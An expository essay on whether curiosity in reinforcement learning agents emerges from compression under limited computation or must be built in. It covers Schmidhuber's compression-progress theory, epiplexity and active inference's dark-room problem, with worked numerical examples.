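# Does curiosity emerge from compression under limited computation, or must it be built in? The evidence from reinforcement learning

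## What it means for curiosity to emerge

In everyday speech, curiosity is the wish to find things out, whether or not they are useful. Researchers who build artificial agents use the word more narrowly, for a tendency to seek out observations from which the agent can learn. For more than thirty years they have mostly produced this tendency by adding a term to the agent's objective that increases when the agent meets something new or improves its predictions. Some of them suspect that this term is unnecessary. They think an agent that must predict a large world with limited computation will come to look for what it can learn, even if no designer builds that tendency in.

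Experiments can partly settle whether curiosity emerges from compression under limited computation or must be built in. The answer also depends on how curiosity and limited computation are defined, and writers on the subject do not all define either term the same way.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward, a numerical signal. The agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game's screen, and picks an action according to its policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The environment then changes, and the agent gets a new observation and a reward, which is often zero. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Extrinsic reward is reward for the task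 itself, such as points in a game. Intrinsic reward is reward that the designer has the system compute from the agent's own predictions, memory or learning, whatever the task.

Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard method, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent has no reason to explore, because gathering information reduces reward now and increases it later.

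Trying an unfamiliar option can increase total reward even when a familiar one looks better for the next attempt. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines, each of which returns one coin or nothing per pull. Long experience shows that the left machine pays on 60% of pulls. Nobody has tried the right one, and every payout rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the best guess for a single pull is 50%. With only one pull remaining, the gambler should choose the left machine. With ten, the gambler can do better by trying the right machine once, staying with it if it pays and otherwise switching to the left for good. A win raises the estimated payout rate of the right machine to two thirds, and a loss lowers it to one third. The first pull earns 0.5 coins on average, 0.1 less than the left machine would. Each of the other nine earns about 0.63 (half the time two thirds, half the time 0.6), a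 gain of 0.3 coins over the nine pulls. The total is 6.2 coins on average, against 6.0 for never trying the right machine.

RL researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to learn about the environment, and exploitation means acting on what one already knows. The gambler's only reward is coins. Murphy describes the general version, in which an agent assigns a probability to every way its environment might work, updates those probabilities after each observation, and takes future updates into account when it plans. Solving that planning problem gives the best possible balance of exploration and exploitation without any bonus for learning.

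An agent with unlimited computation would explore exactly as much as it should, with reward as its only goal, because it could calculate how much exploring would add to its future reward. That calculation is infeasible for all but small problems. It is therefore not obvious why curiosity would emerge in an agent with limited computation, which usually can't work out whether exploring is worthwhile.

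In practice, designers often use randomness to make agents explore. Under the common "epsilon-greedy" rule, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. This is a form of exploration, but the agent does not prefer informative actions to uninformative ones, and the designer supplied the randomness.

### Prediction as compression

People who expect curiosity to emerge from prediction often talk about compression instead, which is the same task. To record a stream of events in few bits, a coding scheme gives short codes to likely events and long codes to unlikely ones. If the model gave an event probability p, the ideal code length for that event is −log₂ p bits, so an event at even odds takes 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about 10. The code length of the data is the sum of these lengths, so a model that gives higher probability to what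 happens yields a shorter record.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that gives heads and tails 50% each uses 1 bit to encode every toss. A model with the correct probabilities uses 0.15 bits for a head and 3.32 for a tail, which averages 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. This reduces a thousand tosses from 1,000 bits to about 470. An overconfident model that puts heads at 99% uses more, an average of 0.68 bits per toss, because each tail now takes 6.6 bits.

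No file contains half a bit, but coding many tosses together can bring the average per toss to a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, the usual method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each toss to a piece whose share of the width equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Ten heads in a row leave an interval 0.35 wide, and naming a number inside it takes about 1.5 bits plus a small overhead. With a coder this good, compression depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that the standard training of language models minimises the same quantity, the average code length in bits. They also show that a compressor can be turned into a predictor, using gzip, an ordinary file compressor.

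If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, no model can encode its tosses in fewer than about 0.47 bits each in the long run. Once a learner has worked out the bias, it gains nothing from watching more tosses, even though tails still surprises it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), rewards an agent for the fall in code length when its model improves. Code length alone measures how well a model compresses the data it has, but doesn't determine what the agent should observe next. An agent free to choose could keep code length short by watching something dull. Any argument that curiosity emerges from compression therefore has to explain how compression would lead an agent to seek out data it can learn from.

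### A weak claim and a strong one

The idea that curiosity emerges comes in two strengths:

1. (Weak) Limited agents that predict well will often *behave* curiously.
2. (Strong) Such agents will come to *value* learning for itself.

The difference would show if an agent faced a closed box that cost a little reward to open and held nothing that could affect later reward. An agent that fits only the weak claim would leave the box shut once it had worked this out. An agent with a curiosity drive, meaning a part that values information or learning for its own sake, might well open it. The test isn't conclusive, because an agent might also open the box out of habit if boxes in training usually held something useful. Where information is nearly always useful, the two agents can behave identically, which is why Nate Soares, in *a mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates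 behaving curiously from valuing curiosity.

Some researchers would not call the first agent curious. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the computation inside the agent, not on its behaviour. The agent must have a model of how the environment responds to its actions, and that model must improve from the current interaction. The agent must choose its actions partly by where it expects the model to improve, and the improvement must outlast the immediate context. The test excludes systems in which task reward alone drives the choice of action. The gambler explores well but fails this test. A more modest term for what it does is emergent exploration, which means exploration by an agent whose objective contains no term that rewards exploring.

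Csaky (2026), in the research agenda *Artificial Agency Program*, comes closest to stating directly that limits produce curiosity. Csaky imagines an agent that cannot stop interacting with its world and perceives it through coarse or noisy senses. Acting, keeping memories and frequently changing its policy all use up the agent's resources, and better predictions would save some of them. So even if nobody rewards the agent for learning progress (the improvement in a model's predictions brought by new experience), it "may nevertheless be forced to optimize toward it". Csaky presents this as a hypothesis to test, which would be weakened if tighter constraints made the agent's behaviour collapse without improving its predictions.

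An agent that is penalised for changing its policy can reduce the penalty by staying in familiar places where there is little left to learn. The penalties that Csaky expects to encourage learning could therefore discourage it. An agent can also predict well without seeking anything out, so showing that tight budgets improve prediction would not establish the weak claim.

A reason for wanting a machine to be curious is also different from a process that makes it curious. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues) argues that a drive to make better use of scarce resources "naturally leads" to curiosity. No machine can store everything it observes, so it has to compress, and compressing data is learning. But the paper concludes that designers should implement the drive to improve as an intrinsic motivation. Its argument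 explains why an engineer might want a curious machine, but the engineer still has to build in the drive that leads to curiosity.

### Where curiosity can come from

The simplest origin of a curiosity drive is a term that the designer writes into the reward. The agent then maximises extrinsic reward plus some multiple of an intrinsic one. It has a curiosity drive in the full sense, but the drive did not emerge, because the designer built it in. Murphy's example is an exploration bonus that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given situation. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares seven of the many others, including bonuses for prediction error, information gain (how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about how its environment works) and learning progress. All seven are built around a predictive model, and they differ in what it predicts or in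 how the designer turns its predictions into reward.

A drive can also be genuine without any person having written it. An outer search can try many reward functions, train an agent on each, and keep the one whose agent does best at the real task. Evolution is the natural example, with surviving offspring as the score. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes an artificial version, the "optimal reward problem" of Sorg and colleagues. Because their learner is limited in its reasoning, it does better at the task when it pursues some reward other than the task reward, and the search finds that reward. If the winning reward includes a bonus for novelty, curiosity has emerged from the search, although the agent received it ready-made. In the artificial version, the designer still chose the score and the range of rewards to try.

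An agent can also learn to seek information because doing so increases its reward, as it did at the slot machines. In meta-reinforcement learning, an RL agent trains on many related tasks, each with its own unknowns, so that it learns how to adapt within a new one. It can learn to gather information first and then use it, if policies that do so collect more reward over the whole set of tasks. Murphy remarks that agents with a memory of past observations typically will not plan to gather information, but that such behaviour can arise through meta-learning. The agent need not value information for its own sake. However, the designer chooses the tasks, and that choice determines whether gathering information increases reward.

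Finally, exploration may be a by-product of how the agent represents its world. Optimistic starting estimates are a textbook example. If the estimated value of every untried action is too high, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will try one after another, because each estimate falls once the action is tried. This looks like curiosity, but the agent has no bonus for novelty and no representation of its own ignorance. If compression alone can produce curiosity, it probably does so in a similar way. A compact model has to describe places the agent has never been in terms of places it has, and its guesses would have to lead the agent to explore the new places, though they could equally lead the agent to avoid them. Designers also sometimes set the starting estimates high on purpose, so the line between emergent and built-in curiosity is not sharp.

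### Three kinds of limit

"Finite computation" is just as vague. Csaky penalises the agent separately for observation, action, computation and memory, while Steunebrink and colleagues count energy, input and time. For the cases that follow, it is useful to distinguish memory, planning depth and model size. A bounded agent is one that has too little of at least one of these to behave ideally in its environment.

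*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) starts with an agent's limited memory. The record of what an agent has seen and done grows without end, so a real agent keeps a finite summary, updates it after every step, and acts on the summary alone. In Delétang and colleagues' measurements, gzip compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 32.3% of its size when it could run straight through, but only to 48.1% when the text arrived in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. The same program compressed less because it could not look back as far. A short memory also makes exploration less worthwhile, since an agent cannot use what it has forgotten.

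An agent can also be limited in how far ahead it plans. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by its failure rate relative to the best possible agent and the greatest goal depth for which that rate holds. At the slot machines, a gambler with ten pulls left who plans only two ahead expects 1.13 coins from trying the right machine and 1.2 from staying on the left. The gambler stays, faces the same comparison at the next pull, and never explores, though exploring would earn more on average. If we add an imaginary tenth of a coin for the first pull of an untried machine, trying the right machine is worth 1.23, so the gambler tries it and on average goes home with more real coins. A limit on planning can therefore make a curiosity drive useful, but it doesn't create the drive, since somebody had to add the bonus in this example.

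Last, a model may have too few parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to capture the regularities in its world. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on Wikipedia text, and those with 200,000, 800,000 and 3.2 million parameters compressed a gigabyte of it to 30.9%, 21.7% and 17.0% of its original size. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 8.9%. But decoding the compressed file requires the model, and adding the model's size raises Llama 2's figure to 1,408.9%, while the 3.2-million-parameter network's rises only to 17.7%. Llama 2 predicts the text best but has by far the worst total, because the space it saves on one gigabyte is much smaller than the model itself. Anyone who argues that compression leads to curiosity therefore has to specify whether the model's size counts.

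It is hard to predict whether a small model would lead an agent to explore more or less. In a world too large for its model, the agent never runs out of things to learn, which might keep it exploring indefinitely. But a full model can take in something new only by losing some of what it already holds, and past some point the agent may do better to protect what it knows.

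## Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity as compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on curious agents since 1990. In his resulting theory, curiosity is a drive to compress one's own past better than before. The theory depends on limited computation, because an agent that could find every pattern in its data at once would gain nothing by thinking about it longer. Schmidhuber writes the drive into the reward by hand rather than letting it emerge from compression, and he gives limited computation as his reason.

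### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber's 1990 design had a controller, which chose the agent's actions, and a world model, which predicted what the agent would observe next. The controller received reward whenever the model predicted badly, an arrangement now known as a prediction-error bonus. Schmidhuber expected the controller to seek out situations that the model got wrong. The model would learn from them and its errors would shrink, leaving less reward there, so the controller would get "bored" and move on.

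Rewarding prediction error works only where practice reduces the error. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that if part of an environment is random, the model keeps making mistakes there, so the controller keeps collecting reward. This failure later became known as the noisy TV problem. Something similar happens where the environment follows a rule that the model would need a very long time to learn. An agent should turn to easier things first, but it can't tell from the size of the error which things are easy.

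His solution was to reward improvement. An extra network, the confidence module, learns to predict how large the world model's error will be in each situation. Both networks learn after every observation, and the controller's reward is the resulting drop in predicted error. If the predicted error was 0.8 before learning and 0.7 afterwards, the reward is 0.1. When the controller observes a noise source, the predicted error settles at a constant value, so the reward falls to about zero even though the error stays large.

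In the experiment, an agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, which reacted to it partly at random and partly by fixed rules. When the agent was rewarded for improving its world model, the model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent explored at random. The benefit of rewarding improvement rather than error is less clear, because the paper compares the curious agent only with random search. The curious agent also took a random action on a fraction of its steps, so its designer had supplied two sources of exploration.

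Schmidhuber and his co-workers developed another version in 1995, which rewarded information gain. From 1997 he used two programs that bet against each other on the outcomes of experiments they proposed. A program could win only by predicting an outcome its opponent got wrong. In 2008 he described all these versions as approximations of a single principle.

### Comparing the old model with the new

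That principle, in *Driven by Compression Progress*, is that an agent should receive intrinsic reward for the number of bits it saves when its model improves:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and C is the code length of that history under a given model. For the thousand tosses of the biased coin, an agent that switches from a model with even odds to one with the correct odds earns a reward of about 530 bits (1,000 − 470), minus any extra bits needed to write down the new model.

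The old and new models must be compared on the same history. Suppose an agent's history takes 500 bits to encode. The agent then makes new observations that take 30 bits to encode under either model, and it learns something that saves 20 bits on the earlier observations. The old model needs 530 bits for the full history and the new model needs 510, so the agent receives a reward of 20 bits. Comparing the original 500 bits with the final 510 would make the learning look like a loss of 10 bits, and an agent scored this way could avoid such losses by observing only what it could already predict.

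The system has four parts: the stored history, a compressor that keeps learning to predict it, the reward formula, and a controller that uses RL to maximize the reward. The designer supplies the storage, the compressor's learning algorithm, the formula, and the RL algorithm. The agent's experience determines which regularities the compressor learns and where the controller directs the agent to look for more.

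In this design, the agent's internal symbols and tastes would emerge, but its preference for learning is built into the formula. Schmidhuber expects the compressor to form symbols for whatever keeps recurring, such as daylight or faces. It should even form one for the agent itself, since the agent takes part in everything it observes. Tastes would depend on what the agent has already learned. He suggests that a human listener finds a song heard ten times in a row too predictable to be interesting and a song in a wholly unfamiliar style too irregular, and that which songs fall in between depends on what the listener already knows.

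The controller can also learn to expect progress in places it has never visited. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, imagines a world where every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

### Three rooms

Suppose that an agent can visit three rooms, and that in each it watches a lamp and notes 100 times whether the lamp is on. In the dark room the lamp is always off, which the model already knows, so the observations cost 0 bits. In the noise room the lamp goes on and off at random, so they cost 100 bits under any model. In the patterned room the lamp follows a rule that the model learns gradually. The same 100 observations cost 100 bits at first, 40 after one round of learning and 10 after another. If we ignore the size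 of the model for now, the figures are:

| Room | Bits at first | Bits after round 1 | Bits after round 2 | Progress in round 1 | Progress in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Patterned | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

An agent that seeks the shortest code length picks the dark room at every stage, since even the fully learned pattern takes 10 bits to encode. Critics of active inference, another theory of behaviour, have emphasised this choice. An agent that seeks the largest error is at first indifferent between the noise room and the patterned room, then settles in the noise room once the pattern becomes easier to predict. An agent that seeks progress goes to the patterned room, where its code length falls by 60 bits and then by 30. If the last 10 bits are random, it then has no reason to prefer any of the three rooms and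 would do better to look for a fourth.

Schmidhuber's preferred measure also counts the size of the model, which can change the result. If the second round of learning shortens the encoded data by 30 bits but lengthens the model by 35, the reward is negative. Over 200 observations of the same kind, it would shorten the data by about 60 bits, and the reward would be positive. So the agent's interest in a pattern depends partly on how much data the pattern helps to compress.

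A real agent also has to estimate its progress, and its estimate can be wrong. cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, an unofficial reconstruction of Schmidhuber's early experiments, simulates an agent that chooses among three regions. One has 4 fixed values that the agent quickly memorises, one is noise, and one has 128 fixed values that take a long time to learn. In one run of 5,000 steps, the agent made 43% of its visits to the region with 128 values, 33% to the noise and 24% to the region with 4. The ranking was the same in all ten runs.

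If the program measured progress exactly, the noise should have attracted no more visits than the memorised region. But the program compares the average error over recent visits with the average over earlier ones, and it counts any increase in error as zero progress. In the noise region these averages differ by chance, so the agent often registers progress where there is none. Testing the old and new models on the same observations, as Schmidhuber's formula requires, would remove most of this error.

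### Why the compressor has to be limited

The patterned room is rewarding only because the compressor learns its rule gradually. Data can be compressed no further than its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A compressor that found this program at once would record the 100 observations in their shortest form from the start, so it would not make the 60 and 30 bits of progress. It could still learn from new observations, since a few tosses are not enough to tell whether a coin is biased, but it could make no progress on the data it already had.

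No algorithm can find the shortest program for every piece of data, and real compressors have limited time. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written Kʳ(x), accounts for this by measuring the length of the shortest program that outputs the data x within r steps. For example, the first million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to store, and simple statistics do not help, because the digits look random. A very short program can compute them, but it runs for longer than a program that prints stored digits. As the permitted time r increases, Kʳ(x) drops from millions of bits to the length of the short program. In Schmidhuber's theory, discovering such a program would bring a very large reward. He also suggests weighing time against length by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so that saving one bit is worth as much as halving the running time.

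Kʳ(x) does not distinguish pattern from noise, however. A thousand random bits and a thousand-bit set of rules can have the same complexity, although only the rules are worth learning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two for an observer with a time limit T. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

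|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the epiplexity of the data, or the structure that this observer can extract. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which the observer has to treat as chance. The dark room has almost no epiplexity or entropy. The noise room has 100 bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign equal probability to every observation. Only the patterned room has much epiplexity.

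A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model and add up how far its code length for each new batch of data is above the final level. Suppose a model learning from the patterned room encodes three fresh batches of 100 observations each in 100, 40 and 10 bits. If 10 bits is the final level, the estimate is 90 + 30 + 0 = 120 bits. The estimate is zero for the dark room and the noise room.

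Epiplexity depends on the observer, and a limited observer can have more to learn than an unlimited one. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computation needs only the rules, since it can simulate everything that follows. A limited observer cannot run the simulation far enough, so it predicts better if it also learns what kinds of objects form on the grid and how they move. This makes its model larger.

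This supports part of the case for emergence by showing how limited computation can give an observer much to learn from a simple world. But an observer with much left to learn won't necessarily seek it out. Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity to guide people who select training data, and their theory does not explain why an agent would select such data for itself.

### Interest as a forecast

Schmidhuber's formula rewards an agent for progress it has already made, but to decide what to study next, the agent needs to know how much progress it can still make. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interest as a forecast of future compression progress. They point out that a controller would have difficulty learning such forecasts because what is interesting changes as the agent learns, checking a forecast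 may require a whole training run, and it is hard to tell which data caused an improvement. So they look for a clue to future progress that works whatever the data are about.

They imagine that an agent has compressed its experience into a string B and then meets a new object o. The object may look random to the agent, have patterns of its own, or reveal a pattern in B, as a law of gravity shortens the record of every falling apple. To cover all three cases, they join B and o into one string and ask how its code length falls as the agent puts in more effort.

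In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's proofs, effort is the number of bits that the agent allows for its model. An extra bit used for memorising shortens the rest of the description by one bit, so the total description length stays the same. When the model captures a real regularity, the total drops. If the last drop came at m bits and the search has since reached t bits without another, the stagnation length is t − m. They prove that the probability of any further drop is about 2 to the power −(t − m), apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each extra bit of stagnation roughly halves the probability, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

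The proof works by counting strings. The more of a string's description is structure, the fewer of its bits are free to vary, and each bit lost halves the number of such strings. Strings with a regularity that appears only after a long stagnation are therefore rare. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter in this analysis, whereas many practical systems rely on the size of the latest progress.

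The forecast also depends on what kind of data the world tends to produce, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber express as a prior, a probability for every possible string:

- The Length Prior treats the data as if someone had typed them at random. Further drops are unlikely, and one that does come saves only about 2 bits.
- The Algorithmic Prior treats the data as the output of a program that someone typed at random. If the current description is 100 bits longer than the model size that the search has reached, a further drop is about 99 times as likely as under the Length Prior, and it saves about 50 bits. Expected progress is therefore about 2,500 times as large.
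- The Speed Prior also favours programs that finish quickly. Expected progress is close to zero, because a description that takes very long to compute has almost no weight.

These proofs use the busy beaver function to translate model size into running time. The function gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. It grows faster than any computable function, so no physical machine could run for that long. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. Tag systems repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. Rule 110 updates a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven.

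The experiments ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps each, covering about 120 million tag systems, 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110 and 2.3 billion Brainfuck programs. Where several programs produced the same output, the experiments tracked how the length of the shortest one fell as more time was allowed. In all three systems, outputs with a recent drop had more compression still to come on average, and this average shrank as the time since the last drop increased. The Speed Prior's predictions were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

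These experiments tested a statistical regularity in the outputs of very short programs, and no agent in them learned anything or chose what to study. The real world may also differ from all three priors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather and living things keep yielding discoveries at many scales, so a long record of progress would be a better guide than the latest drop alone. An agent that followed the stagnation rule could give up on a hard subject shortly before a breakthrough. And an agent would follow the rule only if a designer built it in or the agent had some other reason to value progress.

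### A large reward for a dull discovery

Compression progress can also reward the wrong discoveries. Looks (2010) illustrates this in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* with a thought experiment he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random starting number, the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. Suppose an agent has recorded 2 million bits from a generator with a seed of 1 million bits. It can find no pattern, so it stores all 2 million. Then it looks up the seed, which is freely available, and now needs to store only the seed and the generator. This saves about a million bits, and a longer seed and recording would save more. By Schmidhuber's formula this is a major discovery, though most people would find it very dull.

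The problem disappears for an agent with unlimited computation. If running time doesn't count, the agent can store a short stretch of the sequence and test every possible seed against it. That program already describes the sequence in about a million bits or fewer, so looking up the seed saves no bits. If the agent instead counts the logarithm of running time, as Schmidhuber proposes, trying all the seeds adds about a million bits to the total. Looks calculates that finding the seed then saves only about 20 bits, a term that grows with the logarithm of the seed's length.

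A real agent cannot try 2 to the power of a million seeds, so it never finds the short description on its own and collects the full reward when it reads the seed. The objection therefore applies to the limited agents for which Schmidhuber designed the theory. Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books and faces but not pseudorandom sequences. That would probably work, but the designer would have to supply a judgement about what is worth knowing as well as the drive to know it.

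Another possible repair is to reward epiplexity, the structure an observer can learn, instead of bits saved. The sequence has low time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity because a short, fast program for it exists, whether or not anyone could find it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer whose running time is limited to a fixed power of the length of the data, the output of a good generator has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Even if the observer sees the seed, the only structure to learn is the short generator program. The reward would therefore stay small however long the sequence was. This reward would differ from Schmidhuber's, and a designer would still have to choose it.

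### The cost of measuring progress

To apply the formula exactly, the agent has to run its whole history through both the old and the new model. An agent that did this after every step would make about 500 billion predictions with each model over a million steps. Schmidhuber acknowledges in the 2010 paper that the computation grows with the history, and that earlier systems had checked only parts of it. He suggests that an agent could evaluate its progress during occasional "sleep" phases. But then the reward arrives long after the actions that produced it, and the controller has to work out which actions those were.

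Checking only part of the history can distort the reward. If an agent tests its model only on recent observations, it can forget the patterned room, come back later and receive the same 90 bits of reward for relearning it. A test on the full history would have reduced its reward when it forgot. Epiplexity is no easier to use as a running reward, since *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the usual ways to estimate it gives a signal for each batch of training data with little computation.

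Storage is also a problem. Schmidhuber's first rule is to store everything, and he calculates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second. Steunebrink and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, later called complete storage infeasible for a machine with limited resources. Such a machine can therefore only approximate this drive, and the visits to the noise region in cybertronai's simulation show that the choice of approximation affects what the agent does.

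### Why Schmidhuber builds the drive in

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber argues that the curiosity drive "should be prewired, as opposed to be learnt from scratch", to save computation time. He notes that universal RL methods would discover curiosity on their own, to the extent that it helps them earn external reward. One such method is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and needs unlimited computation. But a real agent can perform only a limited number of operations per second, and it may rarely receive any external reward from which to learn that curiosity is useful.

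Schmidhuber gives limited computation as a reason to build curiosity in, though others cite the same limits as a reason to expect it to emerge on its own. His argument assumes that understanding the past helps with future tasks, and he explicitly excludes environments where curiosity does harm. The argument also leaves open whether a slower process, such as evolution or training on many tasks, could build curiosity in without a human designer.

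In Schmidhuber's theory, compression defines what the curiosity drive seeks but does not produce the drive. Ordinary unsupervised learning, he writes, "just analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it". If we removed the reward from his system and kept the compressor, the compressor would still learn the rule of the patterned room whenever the agent happened to be there, but the agent would have no incentive to go there.

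One system designed around limited resources is consistent with this. AERA, an architecture that Steunebrink and colleagues describe, builds predictive models from experience, deletes those that fail and converts reliable ones into faster code. Its designers had not included curiosity among its principles and later found that it was "missing an exploration heuristic", which they proposed to add. This is weak evidence because they did not test whether exploration would emerge, but AERA evidently still needed the heuristic even though it learned under tight limits.

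The need to compress may arise without a designer. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that a system that survives by regulating itself in an uncertain world has to predict that world, and that with finite resources it can do so only by compressing. They add that a rule that holds in only some environments needs a correction in each new one, so over time efficient compression favours rules that hold everywhere. But their main claims concern a learner that does not choose its data. They leave the rewards that drive exploration to the theory of Schmidhuber, who gets from compression to curiosity only by adding such a reward.

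## Active inference and the dark-room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and many colleagues developed active inference, a theory of perception and action in which an agent's only aim is to keep its surprise low. Friston and others argue that such an agent will explore without the added reward for learning that Schmidhuber uses. Their argument is the best-known version of the claim that curiosity follows from prediction alone.

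### Surprise and free energy

In this theory, an observation's surprise is its code length under the agent's model, −log₂ p bits. Calculating it exactly is often infeasible, because the agent would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden situation that could have produced the observation. The agent therefore minimises free energy, which is easier to compute and never lower than the surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give several equivalent formulas for it, including this one:

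F = −log₂ p(o) + KL[Q(x|o) ‖ p(x|o)]

Here o is the observation and x is the hidden state of the world that produced it. Under the agent's model, the correct belief about x after observing o is p(x|o), and Q(x|o) is the belief the agent actually forms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the two in bits and is zero only when they match.

Suppose a prize lies behind a left or a right door with equal probability. A lamp shows red for left and green for right, but it is wrong 10% of the time. Both colours are equally likely, so seeing red has a surprise of 1 bit. The probability that the prize is behind the left door is then 90%. An agent that adopts this belief has a free energy of 1 bit, while an agent that stays at 50% has a free energy of 1.74 bits. In active inference, an agent lowers its free energy by revising its beliefs (perception) or by changing what it observes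 (action).

### The dark room

An agent whose only goal is to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton presents the objection as a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise only by how often it has received each sensation, it should block its senses or move to the dullest place available. If it can measure surprise against any model, almost any behaviour counts as avoiding surprise, and the theory is true by definition.

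Friston replies by distinguishing the entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), which is low in a dark room, from their average surprise under the agent's model m, H(s|m). If the model gives darkness a probability of one in a thousand, darkness carries about 10 bits of surprise, so the agent leaves. Cave animals have models that fit caves, so they stay. In Friston's view, natural selection gave most animals models that give a changing world high probability, because those animals have to survive in one.

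This answers the objection, but it moves the drive into the agent's expectations. Thornton imagines four camera robots in a football stadium, which all minimise surprise and differ only in how they assign probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another does nothing, because it expects blobs. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark concludes that we must then explain how creatures came to have their expectations. Friston thinks natural selection can explain this, since he regards it as a slower process that also minimises free energy.

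The designer of an artificial agent usually has to supply its expectations. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes an agent's preferred observations as "built in" rather than learned, and says that in practice they work much like a reward. The resemblance can be exact, because the probability an agent gives to a preferred state can be read as proportional to e raised to the power of that state's reward, as *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) notes. Making an agent "expect" a stimulating world therefore in effect rewards it for finding one.

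Such an expectation also does not fully explain curiosity, because an agent that finds darkness surprising could walk to a familiar, well-lit room and stay there for good. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish why agents avoid dark rooms from why they actively explore. Active inference uses another quantity to explain exploration.

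### Expected free energy

To choose a plan, an agent has to evaluate observations it has not yet made. Active-inference agents do this with expected free energy, G, and favour plans for which it is low. For one future time step,

G(π) = −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − E[KL[Q(x|o) ‖ Q(x|π)]]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the plan, a sequence of actions.
- o is a future observation, and x is the hidden state at that time.
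- p̃(o) is the probability that the agent's built-in preferences give to o.
- Q(x|π) is what the agent would believe about x under the plan before it observes o, and Q(x|o) is what it would believe afterwards.
- E is an average over the observations and states that the agent predicts under the plan.

The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations, so it makes the agent pursue goals. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. A larger gain lowers G, so this term makes the agent seek information. Friston and his colleagues call the gain "salience" when it concerns the current state of the world and "novelty" when it concerns how the world works.

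Suppose the agent can look at one of two lamps before it picks a door. Lamp A is the one described above, and lamp B turns red or green at random. The agent has no preference between the colours, so p̃ gives each of them 50% and the first term is 1 bit for either lamp. Looking at lamp A would move the agent's belief from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.53 bits, while looking at lamp B would leave it unchanged. G is therefore 0.47 bits for lamp A and 1 bit for lamp B, so the agent looks at lamp A and, unlike an agent with a prediction-error bonus, is not drawn to noise.

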